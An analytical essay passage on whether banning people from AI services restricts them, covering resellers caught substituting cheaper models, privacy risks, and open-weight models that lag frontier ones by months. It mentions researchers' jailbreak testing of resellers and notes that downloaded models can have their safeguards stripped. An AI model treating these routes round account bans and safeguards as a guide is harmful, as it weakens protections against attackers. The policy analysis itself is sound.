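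The market for English speakers looks much smaller. In mid-2026 Okta, which sells identity-checking software, found more than half a dozen services on underground forums and messaging platforms and said these were only a fraction of the total. Two accidentally revealed that they had fewer than a thousand users each. Okta also found a seller with a history of cheating customers, who charged $40 for an account on an AI video service and falsely promised that its free trial would become a paid membership.

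Price is also only one cost. Someone who buys through a reseller may not get the model he paid for. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. They then tested three of the most popular, covering eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at each, or 24 in all. (Qian's article says that the team audited all 17.)

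The researchers identified each model by sending it a fixed set of questions and comparing its answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 tested did not match the model advertised, and some looked like much cheaper ones. In trials with known models, the method wrongly flagged a genuine model 3% of the time, so false positives would explain about one of the eleven. The method is less reliable at identifying the substitute. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5 resembled a small open-weight model, yet they did almost as well as the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test, which a small model should not be able to do.

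A service could also pass the identity test and still perform badly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly when the researchers used it directly, but about 37% through each of the three resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers switched off or cut back the model's reasoning to save money.

Some of the resellers charged the official price or more, and the researchers found no link between price and quality, although 24 results are too few to rule one out. Four of the 17 resellers have since closed. The audit did not include Claude, so it cannot show how often Claude's resellers cheat, but they have the same opportunity and motive.

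Resellers also put their customers' privacy at risk. The operator can read every request and answer, including any employer's code that a programmer sends. Zhang and colleagues could find no clear public identity for the people behind 15 of the 17 services, and Qian reports warnings that operators might use what they learn for fraud or blackmail.

These drawbacks matter differently to someone planning an attack. He avoids a company that might report him to the police, but gives his plans to an operator who might sell them. He also cannot easily tell a correct answer from a wrong one. A programmer finds out that the model is poor when the code fails, but a would-be poisoner may not learn that the chemistry is wrong until the plan fails or injures him. The resellers in the audit also tended to give less harmful answers than the official service when the researchers tried to get round the safeguards.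 With one technique, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 on the official service and about 0.67 through the resellers.

Friction remains, but it now comes from the product's lower quality instead of its price, and a careless customer may not notice it.

### Another company, or a model nobody can recall

Most people who lose an AI account do not need a reseller, because they can go to a competitor. A ban by one company therefore denies them only the capabilities that no other company will give them.

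What a denial takes away depends on how many people find a replacement and how good it is. Let e be the share of denied people who find one, and q its usefulness compared with the original, from 0 to 1. Then:

capability removed = 1 − e × q

An illegally bought pistol is about as deadly as a legal one, so for guns q, the usefulness of the replacement relative to the original, is close to 1. The effect of a ban therefore depends almost entirely on e, the share of refused buyers who find a replacement. If 60% of them find a gun elsewhere, the ban removes 40% of the group's access. With AI, nearly everyone finds a replacement, so the effect depends mostly on how much worse the replacement is. If e is 95%, the ban removes only 14.5% of access when the replacement is 90% as useful, but 52.5% when it is half as useful. These numbers are invented for illustration.

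Open-weight models limit how long a person denied a frontier model has to use a worse one. At the end of 2026 the best open-weight models trail the best public closed models by some months. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the average lag was about three months. The lag could be considerably longer for a specialised skill such as designing a cyberattack, because it varies between skills and developers can tune models to do well on popular tests.

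Suppose downloadable models take six months to match a dangerous skill, and a company bans a man one month after it releases a model with that skill. Five months into the ban, he can download a model that is just as good at it. If the ban lasts a year, then for the remaining seven months it denies him only what newer models have added. Unlike a reseller's customer, he can also remove the model's safeguards, and nobody can take his copy back.

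Someone without the hardware for the largest models can pay a hosting company to run them, and the company could check the customer's identity. But many companies sell this service, and they compete on price and convenience. ATF could regulate gun kits because the sellers were American companies. Several leading publishers of open-weight models are in China, where an American rule would not bind them.

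How much a delay of a few months is worth depends on the type of harm:

- **Biological weapons.** An attacker may need a certain level of expertise and no more. Once an open-weight model provides it, bans on newer models no longer matter much for that attack. The delay is useful only if governments use it, for example to make DNA suppliers screen their orders.
- **Cyberattacks.** Defenders can use a head start again with each better model, so keeping attackers a few months behind is worth something every time.
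- **Planned shootings.** The information is ordinary, so a denial gains almost no time.

### Whom friction stops

In Chicago, guns were hardest to get for people without connections. Venkatesh interviewed 116 young gun owners outside the gangs, of whom 40% had got their gun from a relative and 35% from someone in a gang. An isolated young man with no such contacts would have struggled to get a gun, but he could easily get another AI account, because the sellers deal with strangers. Since some mass attackers are isolated, this is one of the most important differences between denying people guns and denying them AI.

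Small obstacles may still stop people who act on impulse, because they might not bother to open another account that night. The Tumbler Ridge attacker, by contrast, had months to use her second account.

Professional criminals respond to cost. Okta, which sells passkey software, recommends that AI companies require a passkey, a login credential tied to a device, from everyone who signs up, because this would make opening accounts in bulk too expensive. It concedes that a determined person could still open one account. The measure would hurt fraudsters who need thousands of accounts and the resellers they buy from.

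Foreign AI developers have the resources to keep replacing accounts, but they need millions of answers, which gives the provider many chances to detect them. A lone attacker may need only a few dozen answers, so limits on bulk use will hardly affect him. He can get those answers from one borrowed account, a rival company's free service or a model on a rented machine.
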